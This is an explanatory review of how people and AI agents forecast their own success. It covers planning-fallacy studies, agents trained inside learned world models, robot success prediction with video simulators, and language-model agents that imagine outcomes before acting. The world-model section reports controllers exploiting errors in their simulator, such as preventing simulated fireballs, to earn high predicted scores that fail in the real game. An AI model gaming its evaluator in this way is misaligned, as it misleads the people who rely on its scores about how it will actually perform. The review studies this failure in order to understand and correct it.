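Such perfect predictions are suspicious because a student who plans to read for two hours can stop after two hours, so the plan may have determined the result. The students also timed themselves and were taking a course on how to study, and the analysis excluded those who didn't complete the task. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people underestimate every kind of work.

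### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

The inside-view explanation of the planning fallacy is that people build a forecast from their plan and neglect what happened before. Roy (2014) argues instead, in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, that people do consult the past but often remember tasks as shorter than they were, so forecasts based on these memories are also too short. Factors that distort memories of a task's duration, such as its length or unfamiliarity, tend to distort predictions in the same direction. People who often get feedback on how long their tasks take estimate durations well.

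The two explanations differ on whether recalling past tasks should improve people's predictions. It should help if people have been neglecting accurate memories, but if they remember the tasks as taking less time than they did, they will need to learn the true durations.

Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who received no special instructions expected to finish it after 5.5 days and took 6.8. Another group first described how they had done on similar assignments and was told to keep this in mind, but still predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The average underestimate disappeared only in a group that also wrote a story in which their usual pattern repeated itself. That group's individual predictions were still no more accurate, because its members guessed too late about as often as too early.

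Misremembering how long assignments take cannot explain these results. A student who remembered hour-long assignments as taking 30 minutes would be wrong by half an hour, while the average error was more than a day. The students also remembered that they usually finished only about one day before a deadline, but they did not base their forecasts on this history. Forecasts that repeated it would have been too pessimistic for the tutorial.

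One reason may be that people explain their delays away. Students who finished the tutorial late attributed this to causes that were more temporary, and more specific to that kind of assignment, than the causes given by students who finished on time. A student who blames a visitor for last month's late essay may see no reason to expect this month's to be late. In a further study, people who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past, perhaps because they found it harder to imagine the other person's week in detail. They overestimated the time, so relying on past cases does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

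Memory is more likely to matter when people forecast working time in minutes, because such forecasts exclude days spent on other things. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (Thomas and König, 2018) reports three experiments, with 40, 80 and 80 students. In the first session, students either formatted an essay on a computer or built a toy castle. A week later, they all formatted the same essay.

In the first experiment, students who were new to the essay predicted about 16 minutes and took 34. When they did it again a week later, they predicted 33 minutes and took 30. Students who had built the castle instead predicted 20 minutes for the essay and took 38. In the third experiment, most students said they had based their prediction on the previous task, even if that task was the castle. This counts against the claim that people ignore the past, though the students had done the previous task only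 a week earlier, in the same laboratory.

The results also fit the memory explanation poorly. In the third experiment, the researchers told half the students how long the first task had taken, but those students made no better predictions than the rest. Perhaps the others remembered the length of a half-hour task well enough after a week that the feedback had no error to correct. Roy cites an earlier experiment in which correcting people's memories did improve their predictions.

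The students who repeated the essay predicted their times more accurately, but much of that improvement came from practice making them faster. In the third experiment, their average prediction was nearly the same as the castle builders', at 23.6 minutes compared with 24.3. The repeaters took 22.7 minutes, and the castle builders took 31.4.

The evidence on finishing dates favours the inside-view explanation, since people had a useful record and did not use it. When people forecast working time, they seem to start from an earlier task, and the forecast depends on how closely that task resembles the new one. Both results can be explained without assuming that people are optimistic by temperament.

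### Whether people update their beliefs optimistically

Some psychologists nevertheless think that optimism is a general feature of human thinking. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Participants estimated their chance of suffering misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, saw the average rate for people like them, and then estimated their own chance again. They lowered their estimates when the average was below their own figure more than they raised them when it was above. This could explain why people stay optimistic even after seeing accurate information about their risks.

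Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern in people who have no bias at all. In an invented example, four people know exactly how their risk of burglary compares with the average, but they are wrong about the average. The experimenter tells them that the average is 20%.

| Own risk | Believed average | First estimate | Correct new estimate | The experiment counts 20% as |
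|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 30% | 60% | 40% | good news |
| Twice the average | 10% | 20% | 40% | no news |
| Half the average | 30% | 15% | 10% | bad news |
| Half the average | 10% | 5% | 10% | bad news |

All four people revise their estimates correctly. But the response to good news is a drop of 20 points, while the two responses to bad news, a drop of 5 and a rise of 5, average zero, so the group looks strikingly optimistic. This is partly because the experiment compares the average with each person's own risk, although the information they received is about the average. The person in the third row learns that burglary is rarer than she thought, but the experiment classifies this as bad news that she ignored. Dividing each change by the size of the surprise would not solve the problem, because her estimate would still appear to have moved in the wrong direction.

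Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in their five experiments. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that those experiments were flawed, and that the bias remained when they reanalysed their group's earlier data in the way the critics recommended. In 2022, Jason Burton, Shah and colleagues ran the task with events that were neither good nor bad. They again found lopsided updating, which a wish for good news cannot explain, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. A lopsided result on this task is therefore not enough to establish optimism, although the dispute has not shown that people update without bias.

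The task would be an indirect guide to forecasts of success, because participants do not attempt anything. The experiment records a change in belief but does not track who develops Alzheimer's disease, so there is no outcome to compare the belief with.

Roy raises a similar doubt about other signs of optimism. People tend to underestimate their chance of rare events and overestimate their chance of common ones. In such studies, many rare events are unpleasant, like cancer, and many common ones are pleasant, like owning a car, so this tendency can look like optimism. It is also possible for most people to be better than average. If a few terrible drivers cause most accidents, the typical driver has fewer accidents than average, so someone who claims to be a better driver than average may be right.

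### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The difficulty of a task also affects whether people seem overconfident. In quiz experiments published in 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy found that people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and often underestimated them on easy ones. Yet people tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones, so general self-flattery cannot explain both results.

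Uncertainty can explain why people overestimate their own scores on a hard quiz yet believe they did worse than others. Suppose someone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a typical quiz and has only a rough impression of how this one went. A sensible estimate lies between the impression and the usual score, as in Kahneman and Tversky's advice about predicting a manuscript's sales. If the two deserve equal weight, a person who scored 2 on a hard quiz will estimate 3.5 on average, and a person who scored 8 on an easy quiz will estimate 6.5. People know even less about how others did, so their estimate for others should stay closer to 5, perhaps 4.25 on the hard quiz, which is higher than the 3.5 they estimate for themselves.

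This pattern appears when researchers sort tasks by actual difficulty. If they sort the same forecasts by expected difficulty, the pattern can reverse, so that people seem underconfident about hard tasks instead of overconfident. In the study by Brady and colleagues, students who expected their work to be challenging overestimated how long it would take by more than students who expected it to be easy. Some people who expect a hard task have misjudged an easy one, so their forecasts turn out too pessimistic.

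Forecasts about movement may be an exception. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people gambled on their own aim. The participants behaved as though they underestimated their chances on hard shots and overestimated them on easy ones, which is the reverse of the pattern in quizzes.

Difficulty does not explain every difference in confidence either. Fleming and colleagues and Otomo and Kawachi both adjusted their tasks so that people would be right about 71% of the time, yet people who compared dots were overconfident and those who looked for a patch were underconfident, whether they gave their ratings before or after answering. The rating scales may be part of the reason. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tasks, but the lowest possible rating was 50% in the dot task, while three of the six possible ratings in the patch task were below 50%. Anyone who used "20%"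 to mean "not very sure" would have looked far less confident than someone who felt the same and had to choose "50%".

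## World models checked against the real environment

An agent with a learned world model can run its actual policy in simulation, and engineers can then run the same policy in the real environment. Because the simulation represents the agent almost exactly, a wrong forecast points mainly to an error in the world model or the success test. Engineers also know that the agent ran a simulation, which experiments on people can rarely establish.

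### Practising inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If it also learns a world model, it can do much of its practice inside that model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

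The agent first acts in the real environment and records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It uses these records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next situation and the reward. To simulate a run, the agent picks a starting situation, uses its policy to choose an action, and has the model predict the result, then repeats the last two steps. The predicted return is the sum of the predicted rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Over many simulated runs, the agent adjusts its policy towards actions that raise this return. It then acts in the real environment with the new policy, and the new records correct the model in situations the old policy never reached.

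If an agent earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and delay doesn't reduce the reward, its average return over many simulated runs is its predicted success rate. With other rewards, the average return may not show how often the agent succeeds. For example, if it earns a point for every moment it survives, an average of 500 could mean that every attempt lasts 500 moments, or that half last 1,000 and half end immediately.

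Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, made this work with raw game images. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list, and a small controller chose the actions. The later Dreamer programs merged the first two networks into one jointly trained model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The latest version, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside its model, without playing the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

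The diamonds are evidence that skills learned in the model carried over to the real game. They are weaker evidence that the predicted returns were right, because a model that overrated every plan by the same amount would produce the same policy as an accurate one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task in which a jointed arm has to swing itself upright, and found little difference over 30 test episodes. The paper attributes this to the agent predicting only a short way ahead and planning again at every step, so the result doesn't show whether a single forecast made at the start would be accurate for the whole attempt.

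### How quickly predictions drift

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) studied what makes errors compound. They built an artificial system with a three-number state and a setting ρ that controls whether disturbances die out or grow, much like the constant L in the earlier derivation. When ρ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

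The system's dynamics affected the prediction error more than anything else the researchers varied. Raising the noise from 10 to 15 times its normal level also made the predictions 15 times worse. The type of model and the details of its training mattered less. Some tasks are therefore hard to simulate however good the learning method is.

The researchers supplied the sequence of actions, so their measurements do not cover a policy that reacts to its observations. In newer systems the policy does react, and the model generates images instead of a few numbers. *WoVR* (2026) describes how, when robots practise in such models, errors accumulate as the policy and the model respond to each other, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors.

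*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) isolates the effect of feeding a world model its own output. An agent explored newly generated worlds for 512 steps, and whenever it returned to a room, the model predicted what was in it. The record of the session held the true rooms in one setting and the model's own predictions in the other. A method that let the model look further back in the record helped only when the record held the true rooms.

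### Winning only inside the model

Ha and Schmidhuber also tried training a controller entirely inside a world model, on a version of the game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The world model had learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. In response, the researchers trained a controller at each of five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its predictions.

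| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the forecast was close to a perfect score, but the controller did no better than random movement in the real game, where random movement averaged 210. A model with so little randomness behaves almost the same way every time, so a trick that works once keeps working. With more randomness, the tricks became unreliable and the controller had to learn to dodge.

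The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the forecast was too low. At 1.30 the forecast was nearly right, but the policy was worse, and two errors had probably cancelled out. The added randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one, while any tricks that still worked in the simulation made it easier. Finding the best temperature requires tests in the real game, because nothing inside the model shows which one it is.

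This is a severe form of the optimizer's curse. An agent that picks the best-looking of ten plans exploits the model's errors only by chance, but training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber note that such policies usually fail in the real environment because they visit situations far from the model's training data. Their controller could also see the model's internal memory, so it had more to exploit than a player who sees only the screen.

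*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. It proves that, with a large enough set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies equally or orders them exactly as the real environment does. The two misranked policies may perform almost equally well, in which case the error matters little, and the theorem does not imply that training will find the error.

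The paper also derives a planning length within which serious reversals cannot happen. The earlier limit for tasks with a single outcome shows roughly why length matters. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, its forecast for a five-step task is off by at most 5 percentage points, so it cannot reverse the ranking of two policies whose real success rates differ by more than 10 points. At 50 steps, the forecast can be off by up to 39 points, and a correct ranking is guaranteed only if the success rates differ by more than 78 points.

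Practice in an imperfect model can still help. *GroundedDream* started from a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations. Such a policy may stay closer to situations the model covers than a controller that starts from nothing. After the policy practiced in a world model built from 80 real robot runs, its success on four real tasks, including stacking cups and inserting test tubes, rose by an average of 20 percentage points. When it practiced in the same model before the researchers had aligned the model's physics with those of the real robot, success also rose, but by only 8 points.

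### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection is to start each simulation from a real recorded situation and stop after a few steps, before errors can grow much. However, as Lambert and colleagues point out, the agent then loses much of the benefit of looking ahead. The loss is greater when the agent is predicting its own chance of success. A five-step simulation does not reach the end of a 50-step task, so the agent needs another estimate of how the remaining steps will go, typically one learned from earlier returns, which makes its forecast partly an outside view.

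Ensembles address a different problem. A single model's forecast doesn't show when it is based on too little data. Engineers therefore train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. If five models put the chance of success between 0.68 and 0.72, engineers can trust the forecast more than if the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.95. But five models take about five times as much computation to train and run, and their predictions can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the robot never dropped anything in the recordings, all five models may omit the possibility that it will.

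An agent can also give less weight to parts of a simulation that may be wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate model to look for parts of a generated robot video that have drifted from reality, and gives the worst of them less influence on training. Other methods subtract a penalty from the return wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Either way, the return is no longer a plain forecast. If a plan would succeed 70% of the time and the agent subtracts 0.2 because the plan is unfamiliar, the result is a cautious basis for choosing but far too low as a forecast. The agent may also never try the plan, and so never collect the data that would resolve the uncertainty.

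The multi-step models of Asadi and colleagues predict several steps ahead directly, so they don't compound errors from intermediate predictions. But they require the actions in advance, and a policy that chooses each action from the latest image can't supply them, because the model doesn't generate the images in between. Lambert and colleagues mention a design that predicts whole trajectories, but it requires a controller that can be written as a formula. *Persistent Robot World Models* keeps single-step prediction and trains the model on its own multi-step rollouts so that it learns to continue from imperfect images. This training requires generating whole sequences, and the resulting model still made tasks look too easy.

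Fresh observations are the most reliable way to correct drift. An agent that observes its environment after every action, as in *Dream-MPC*, starts each new simulation from the real situation. A climber who reassesses at each hold will usually judge the next move well, but she has already started the climb. Fresh observations therefore improve the attempt and any later forecast, but not the forecast made before the first move.

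### Predicting a robot's success rate in video

The most direct way to check a learned world model is to use it to predict a robot policy's success rate, then run the policy on the real robot and compare. Accurate predictions would be useful to robotics companies because real trials are slow and need people to reset the scene.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The team trained Veo, Google's video generator, further on robot recordings until it could show what four cameras would see as the arms followed a given path. In each simulated attempt, the policy started from real camera images and an instruction, then responded to the images Veo generated. People watched each eight-second attempt and marked it as a success or a failure.

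The team compared these predictions with real trials in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box. The simulation ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated each edited image with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulation correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. This measure takes, for each condition, the largest real difference in success rate between it and another condition that the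 simulation ranked in the wrong order, and averages these differences. The correlation is modest evidence because so few kinds of change were compared. The predicted rates were again too low.

The videos also showed why some attempts failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana. In another simulated scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors on it, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. These examples were selected, so they do not give a rate, but they show that a simulation can predict how an attempt will fail as well as whether it will.

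The predictions may be low because the world model makes errors when simulating how the gripper handles objects. The team reports that contact with small objects remains hard to simulate, and shows a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is holding something else. A glitch like that could make a simulated attempt fail when the real one would have succeeded.

Most other studies have found errors in the opposite direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) explains one cause: a world model that has seen mostly successes tends to finish the job, so a gripper that missed the cup lifts it anyway. The comparison model in that paper followed the line

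predicted rate = 0.919 × actual rate + 0.087.

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would get a forecast of about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would get 91%. As in *GroundedDream*, the forecasts overestimate the weakest policies most. After further training on the outcomes of different actions, the average size of the error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled across all 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. Estimating a 50% success rate from about 30 real attempts would give an average error of around 7 points. The "actual" rates came from a physics simulator, which probably differs less from the learned model than a real kitchen does.

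*ProWorld* (2026) also trains on failures, which it generates in simulation, and corrects another cause of overestimated success. Many policies require the robot's joint positions as well as camera images. If the simulation assumes that the arm always ends up where the policy sent it, an arm that has hit an obstacle appears to have arrived. *ProWorld* therefore predicts the joint positions along with the video. Across three policies and four tasks, its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.95. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model on the state of the scene as well as its appearance raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

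Some of the gap between prediction and reality is sampling error. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 50 simulated runs of each policy with 20 real ones and found a correlation of 0.88. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulation would not have matched these results exactly. The kinds of failure in the simulation also broadly matched the real ones, which is less likely to happen by chance than a similar success rate.

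Studies that report high correlations can differ in whether the policy responds to the generated images. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, which reported 0.98, the model received the opening image and the policy's full sequence of actions, and the policy did not respond to the generated images. *DreamTrue* also supplied the actions. This design is a good test of the world model because it excludes other sources of error, but it leaves out cases where the policy reacts to a false image and drifts further off course. If the actions come from a real run, the robot has already made the attempt, so the result may not be a forecast in the ordinary sense.

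When the policy does react to the simulation, it can behave differently than it would in reality, even though the program is identical. For example, a blurred edge in a generated image might make it hesitate over a cup it would normally grasp. The world model's error then appears as a change in the agent's choices.

The success test needs checking as well. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* ran three policies on 17 tasks and scored them with an automatic judge, counting a partial success as half. It checked the judge on 48 real episodes, with equal numbers of successes and failures from each of four tasks. The balance matters because a judge that passed every episode would look accurate on a set made up mostly of successes.

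All these studies compare success rates averaged over many attempts. These averages are useful to an engineer choosing between policies, but a robot about to make one attempt needs to predict whether it will drop this cup in this position. A model could correctly predict that a policy succeeds 60% of the time and still be wrong about which attempts succeed.

### Robots that report their own chances

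A smaller group of researchers has tried to give robots forecasts of this kind. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose that a robot should assess five things: the likely outcome, the quality of its planning method, the quality of its world model, whether it has understood what the user wants, and its past experience of similar tasks. It predicts the outcome by simulation, while its past experience provides an outside view. Because the robot assesses each of the five separately, it could report that its simulations look good but that it has little reason to trust the model behind them.

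Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, tested outcome prediction on single attempts. They trained a world model on recordings of random actions. Before each attempt, they gave the model one observation of the starting state, and the agent's own planner chose actions inside the model until the simulated task ended. Repeating this simulation many times gave a distribution of outcomes, which the agent could use to report, for example, 83% confidence that a ball would reach its target within 15 seconds.

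The researchers compared the forecasts with actual outcomes from 1,000 starting conditions. In a task where a jointed arm pushes a ball, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.088, compared with 0.162 and 0.199 for two simpler models. The low score alone could reflect an easy task, since always forecasting 90% would score 0.09 if the arm succeeded 90% of the time. But the forecast probabilities, from low to high, also matched the observed frequencies fairly closely.

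A second task, balancing a pole on a cart, shows why one simulated run is not enough. With random disturbances added, the full model had a Brier score of 0.175 (lower is better). A model that always predicts a single future can forecast only success or failure, so its Brier score is the share of its forecasts that are wrong. That share was 0.485, about as bad as tossing a coin. Both tasks were computer simulations. The full model accounted for randomness in the task but not for uncertainty about its own accuracy, which the paper leaves for later work.

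*Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains the world model to predict the agent's competence at a task directly, along with what will happen next. This avoids defining success by hand, but the competence estimate may reflect how similar tasks went before as much as the steps of the upcoming task.

A forecast can also help the person in charge of the robot. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters by steering it or letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot simulated the drive 100 times and reported its confidence, from very bad to very good. Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. They also gave up more often, so not every avoided failure became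 a success. Poor reports may have warned them that the task was hard.

The experiment also includes an example of a wrong self-model. For some participants, the researchers made the robot drive badly by replacing about half of its chosen actions with random ones. As the paper describes the method, the 100 simulations still followed the undisturbed policy, so those robots reported how likely they were to succeed without the random actions. Simulating one's own policy gives an accurate self-model only if nothing interferes with the policy afterwards, and a worn motor or a slow connection could cause the same problem.

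Forecasts can also go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested a simulated robot that forecast its chances of delivering cargo to each of three places, then chose one. In some trials the obstacles moved after it had set off. One version of the robot kept to its first forecast, while another compared what it saw with what it had predicted and simulated again when an observation was too surprising. The second version made significantly more deliveries when the obstacles moved, and about as many when they did not. Its first forecast was no better than the other version's, so the gain came entirely from noticing that the forecast no longer applied.

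*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) tested the method on a real wheeled robot that encountered sandbags and a cardboard box on its route. The world model was a hand-built simulator rather than a learned model. In the simulated version of the experiment, a score for how well observations matched predictions averaged 0.88 when the model included a rough patch of ground, 0.16 when the model omitted it, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way.

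The robot's reported confidence weights each simulated run by how far the result falls from the target, so it is not quite a probability of success. Suppose the target is to arrive within 60 seconds, and nine of ten runs take 59 seconds while one takes 600. The robot succeeds in 90% of the runs, but the single long delay outweighs the nine narrow successes, and the reported confidence is far below 90%. A supervisor may want a measure that reflects such delays. The researchers also measured accuracy by comparing the robot's occasional forecasts with ones it made at every time step, using the same simulator. This comparison tests whether the robot updates its forecasts often enough, but not whether it succeeds as often as it predicts.

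Updating the forecast more often adds computing time. Each new forecast required ten simulated drives and took about 46 seconds, for a trip meant to include no more than 60 seconds of driving. Checking for surprises took 0.003 seconds, so the robot could check every second and run the full simulation only when something had changed.

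## Language models that imagine outcomes before acting

An agent that browses websites or plays a text game can simulate outcomes in words, whereas a robot's world model generates images. Given the current page and a possible click, a language model writes a prediction of what will appear next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call such a system a text world model, and their timeline shows these systems multiplying from 2025 onward. Often a single language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and judges which result is best, so a mistaken assumption can affect all three steps.

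### Looking one step ahead

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) popularized the method with WebDreamer, a web agent built on the language model GPT-4o. WebDreamer simulates actions before taking them because an agent cannot take back an order on a real shopping site, whereas a chess program can try a move on a copy of the board and undo it.

On each page, WebDreamer has GPT-4o propose several actions and drop the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, GPT-4o writes a short description of what would change on the page, then rates the imagined result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). WebDreamer averages the ratings over several simulations of each action, carries out the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that follows. In one example from a shopping site, clicking "Electronics"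 scored 0.8, higher than clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into the search box.

The 0.8 is not a probability of success, because an action that is certain to be on track scores 0.5, the same as an action that completes the task half the time and is wrong the other half. The main experiments also simulated only one action at a time, so most simulations stopped long before the end of the task.

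WebDreamer succeeded on 37% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. If the results were independent, this 11-point gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so its true size is uncertain. WebDreamer also scored 6.0 and 4.8 points higher on two other benchmarks. When GPT-4o rated actions without simulating them, only a small part of the improvement remained.

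Looking two or three actions ahead helped less than looking one ahead. After imagining a page, GPT-4o tended to choose a next action that suited the task, even if the imagined page didn't offer it. Every first action then looked fairly promising, so the ratings no longer distinguished good ones from bad ones. This problem is worse when an agent predicts its own success than when it chooses an action, because the prediction has to cover the whole task. For example, an agent that imagines a checkout button whenever it needs one will expect every purchase to succeed.

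There was already some evidence that such simulations were unreliable. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed four language models a web page, an action and two candidates for the next page, one real and the other a similar page from the same session. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, when GPT-4o had to choose among ten actions, seeing the true result of each raised its accuracy from 53% to 73%, so it could use accurate previews when it was given them.

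### Replacing the simulation with a placebo

Removing a simulation also removes text about each action, and that text might help for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) therefore kept the agent the same and changed only the note it read beside each action, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. The agent doesn't know what a cupboard contains until it looks. At each of 1,590 decision points, the agent chose among four actions. One came from a planning program that knew where everything was, two were other possible actions, and one could not work then, such as taking a cup from a shelf the agent had already left. The language model rated each action from 1 to 9. Its choice counted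 as correct if no other option led to a shorter solution. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three language models.

| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
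| Self-written simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Simulations swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True result, with objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

Notes with true results raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points and misleading notes lowered it, so the models evidently used the notes. But their own simulations changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, about the same as the filler.

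Simulating an outcome can lead an agent to a worse choice, as it did in one decision by Llama. The agent was standing at a bin that held the CD it needed. Without notes about outcomes, it rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin at 6.82. Going to the bin would do nothing because the agent was already there, but Llama imagined arriving and finding the CD. Its rating for going to the bin rose to 7.47, and it chose that action. When the note gave the true result, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

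Chen and Chen found that simulations were useful mainly when they correctly predicted whether an action could be carried out. Models that got this right for more of the options chose better, even after accounting for how well they chose without notes. Correctly predicting which objects would come into view made little or no difference. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. Qwen and Gemma did so for only 25% and 27%, but their greater accuracy barely helped them because they already avoided most impossible actions. When they had already rated the impossible action lowest, their simulations correctly reported failure over 80% of the time, compared with about 62% in other cases.

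The experiment may exaggerate how much this kind of prediction matters, since every decision included exactly one impossible action. For the larger models, most of the benefit of seeing the true results came from learning where objects were, which the agents could not have worked out in advance. Hiding the newly visible objects removed more than two thirds of these models' improvement.

Llama did improve, by 5.0 points, when given simulations that Qwen had written for the same actions. Qwen's simulations did not help Gemma, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen. This fits the limit that Lee and colleagues proved, that rollouts add no evidence if an agent computes them from what it already has. Simulations from a second model can add knowledge that the first one lacks.

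### Wrong simulations that still helped

The agents then played 134 whole games of up to 40 steps each, proposing their own actions. The simulations did help here, and the table shows the percentage of games solved.

| How the agent chose | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Took its first choice, without rating options | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rated options without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| With earlier observations as notes | 87.3 | 72.4 |
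| With self-written simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| With simulations swapped between actions | 76.1 | not tested |
| With true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, or from 109 games to 121. That is two more games than it solved with true results, a difference that could easily be luck. Gemma did worse when it rated bare actions than when it took its first choice, and simulation only brought it back to roughly the first-choice level.

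Qwen improved even though its predictions were usually wrong. When the agent went somewhere new because it had imagined the target object there, the object was there only 32% of the time. That is still twice the rate at which the agent found the target on first visits when it had no notes, so the simulations reflected sensible beliefs about where household objects tend to be.

The simulations also reminded the agent of what it had already seen. In one game, Qwen had to find a watch. Without notes, it searched twelve shelves, two cabinets and a safe, then searched the same twelve shelves again until it ran out of steps. With simulations, it first imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser. The armchair had none, and the agent never visited the dresser, which did have one. But it searched new places instead of old ones, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

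A note that made no prediction and only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place produced 6.0 of the 9.0 points of improvement. When the model makes a single decision among four given actions, it can already use most of what it knows about them. Over a whole game the record grows long, so it helps to have the relevant part beside each option. Similarly, a climber may know that a hold is loose but remember it only when she imagines reaching for it.

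These results come from one text game, with one run of each version of the agent, but they are a clear example of lookahead that improves choices without being accurate. Qwen's simulations were a useful guide to where to search but poor forecasts. An agent that took them literally would expect to find the object every time and would be wrong about two times in three. Qwen's 90.3% success rate is therefore not evidence that it could have predicted which games it would win.

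### Agents that can ask for a simulation

Chen and Chen showed the agent the true results, but in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to simulate. They tested nine models that process both images and text, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, and each could call a simulator as a tool. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

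How often the agents used the simulator depended strongly on the model. Llama-4-Maverick called it at least once in nearly every attempt, GPT-5 in 21% of attempts and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. On questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it for more than a tenth of the questions.

Access to the exact simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models. Llama-4-Maverick fell furthest, from 35% to 27%. The two GPT-5 models gained one or two points on average, although GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. Accuracy on the picture questions hardly changed. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered performance further.

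With GPT-4o's help, Qian and colleagues sorted the cases by why the simulator helped or hurt. It helped mostly by improving plans and clarifying the current situation. In the harmful cases, agents often kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread what the simulator showed. On picture questions, they tended to ask for a simulation of the answer they already favoured. If that answer was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible picture of it, and the agent became more confident in its mistake. Comparing simulations of several answers would have been a better test.

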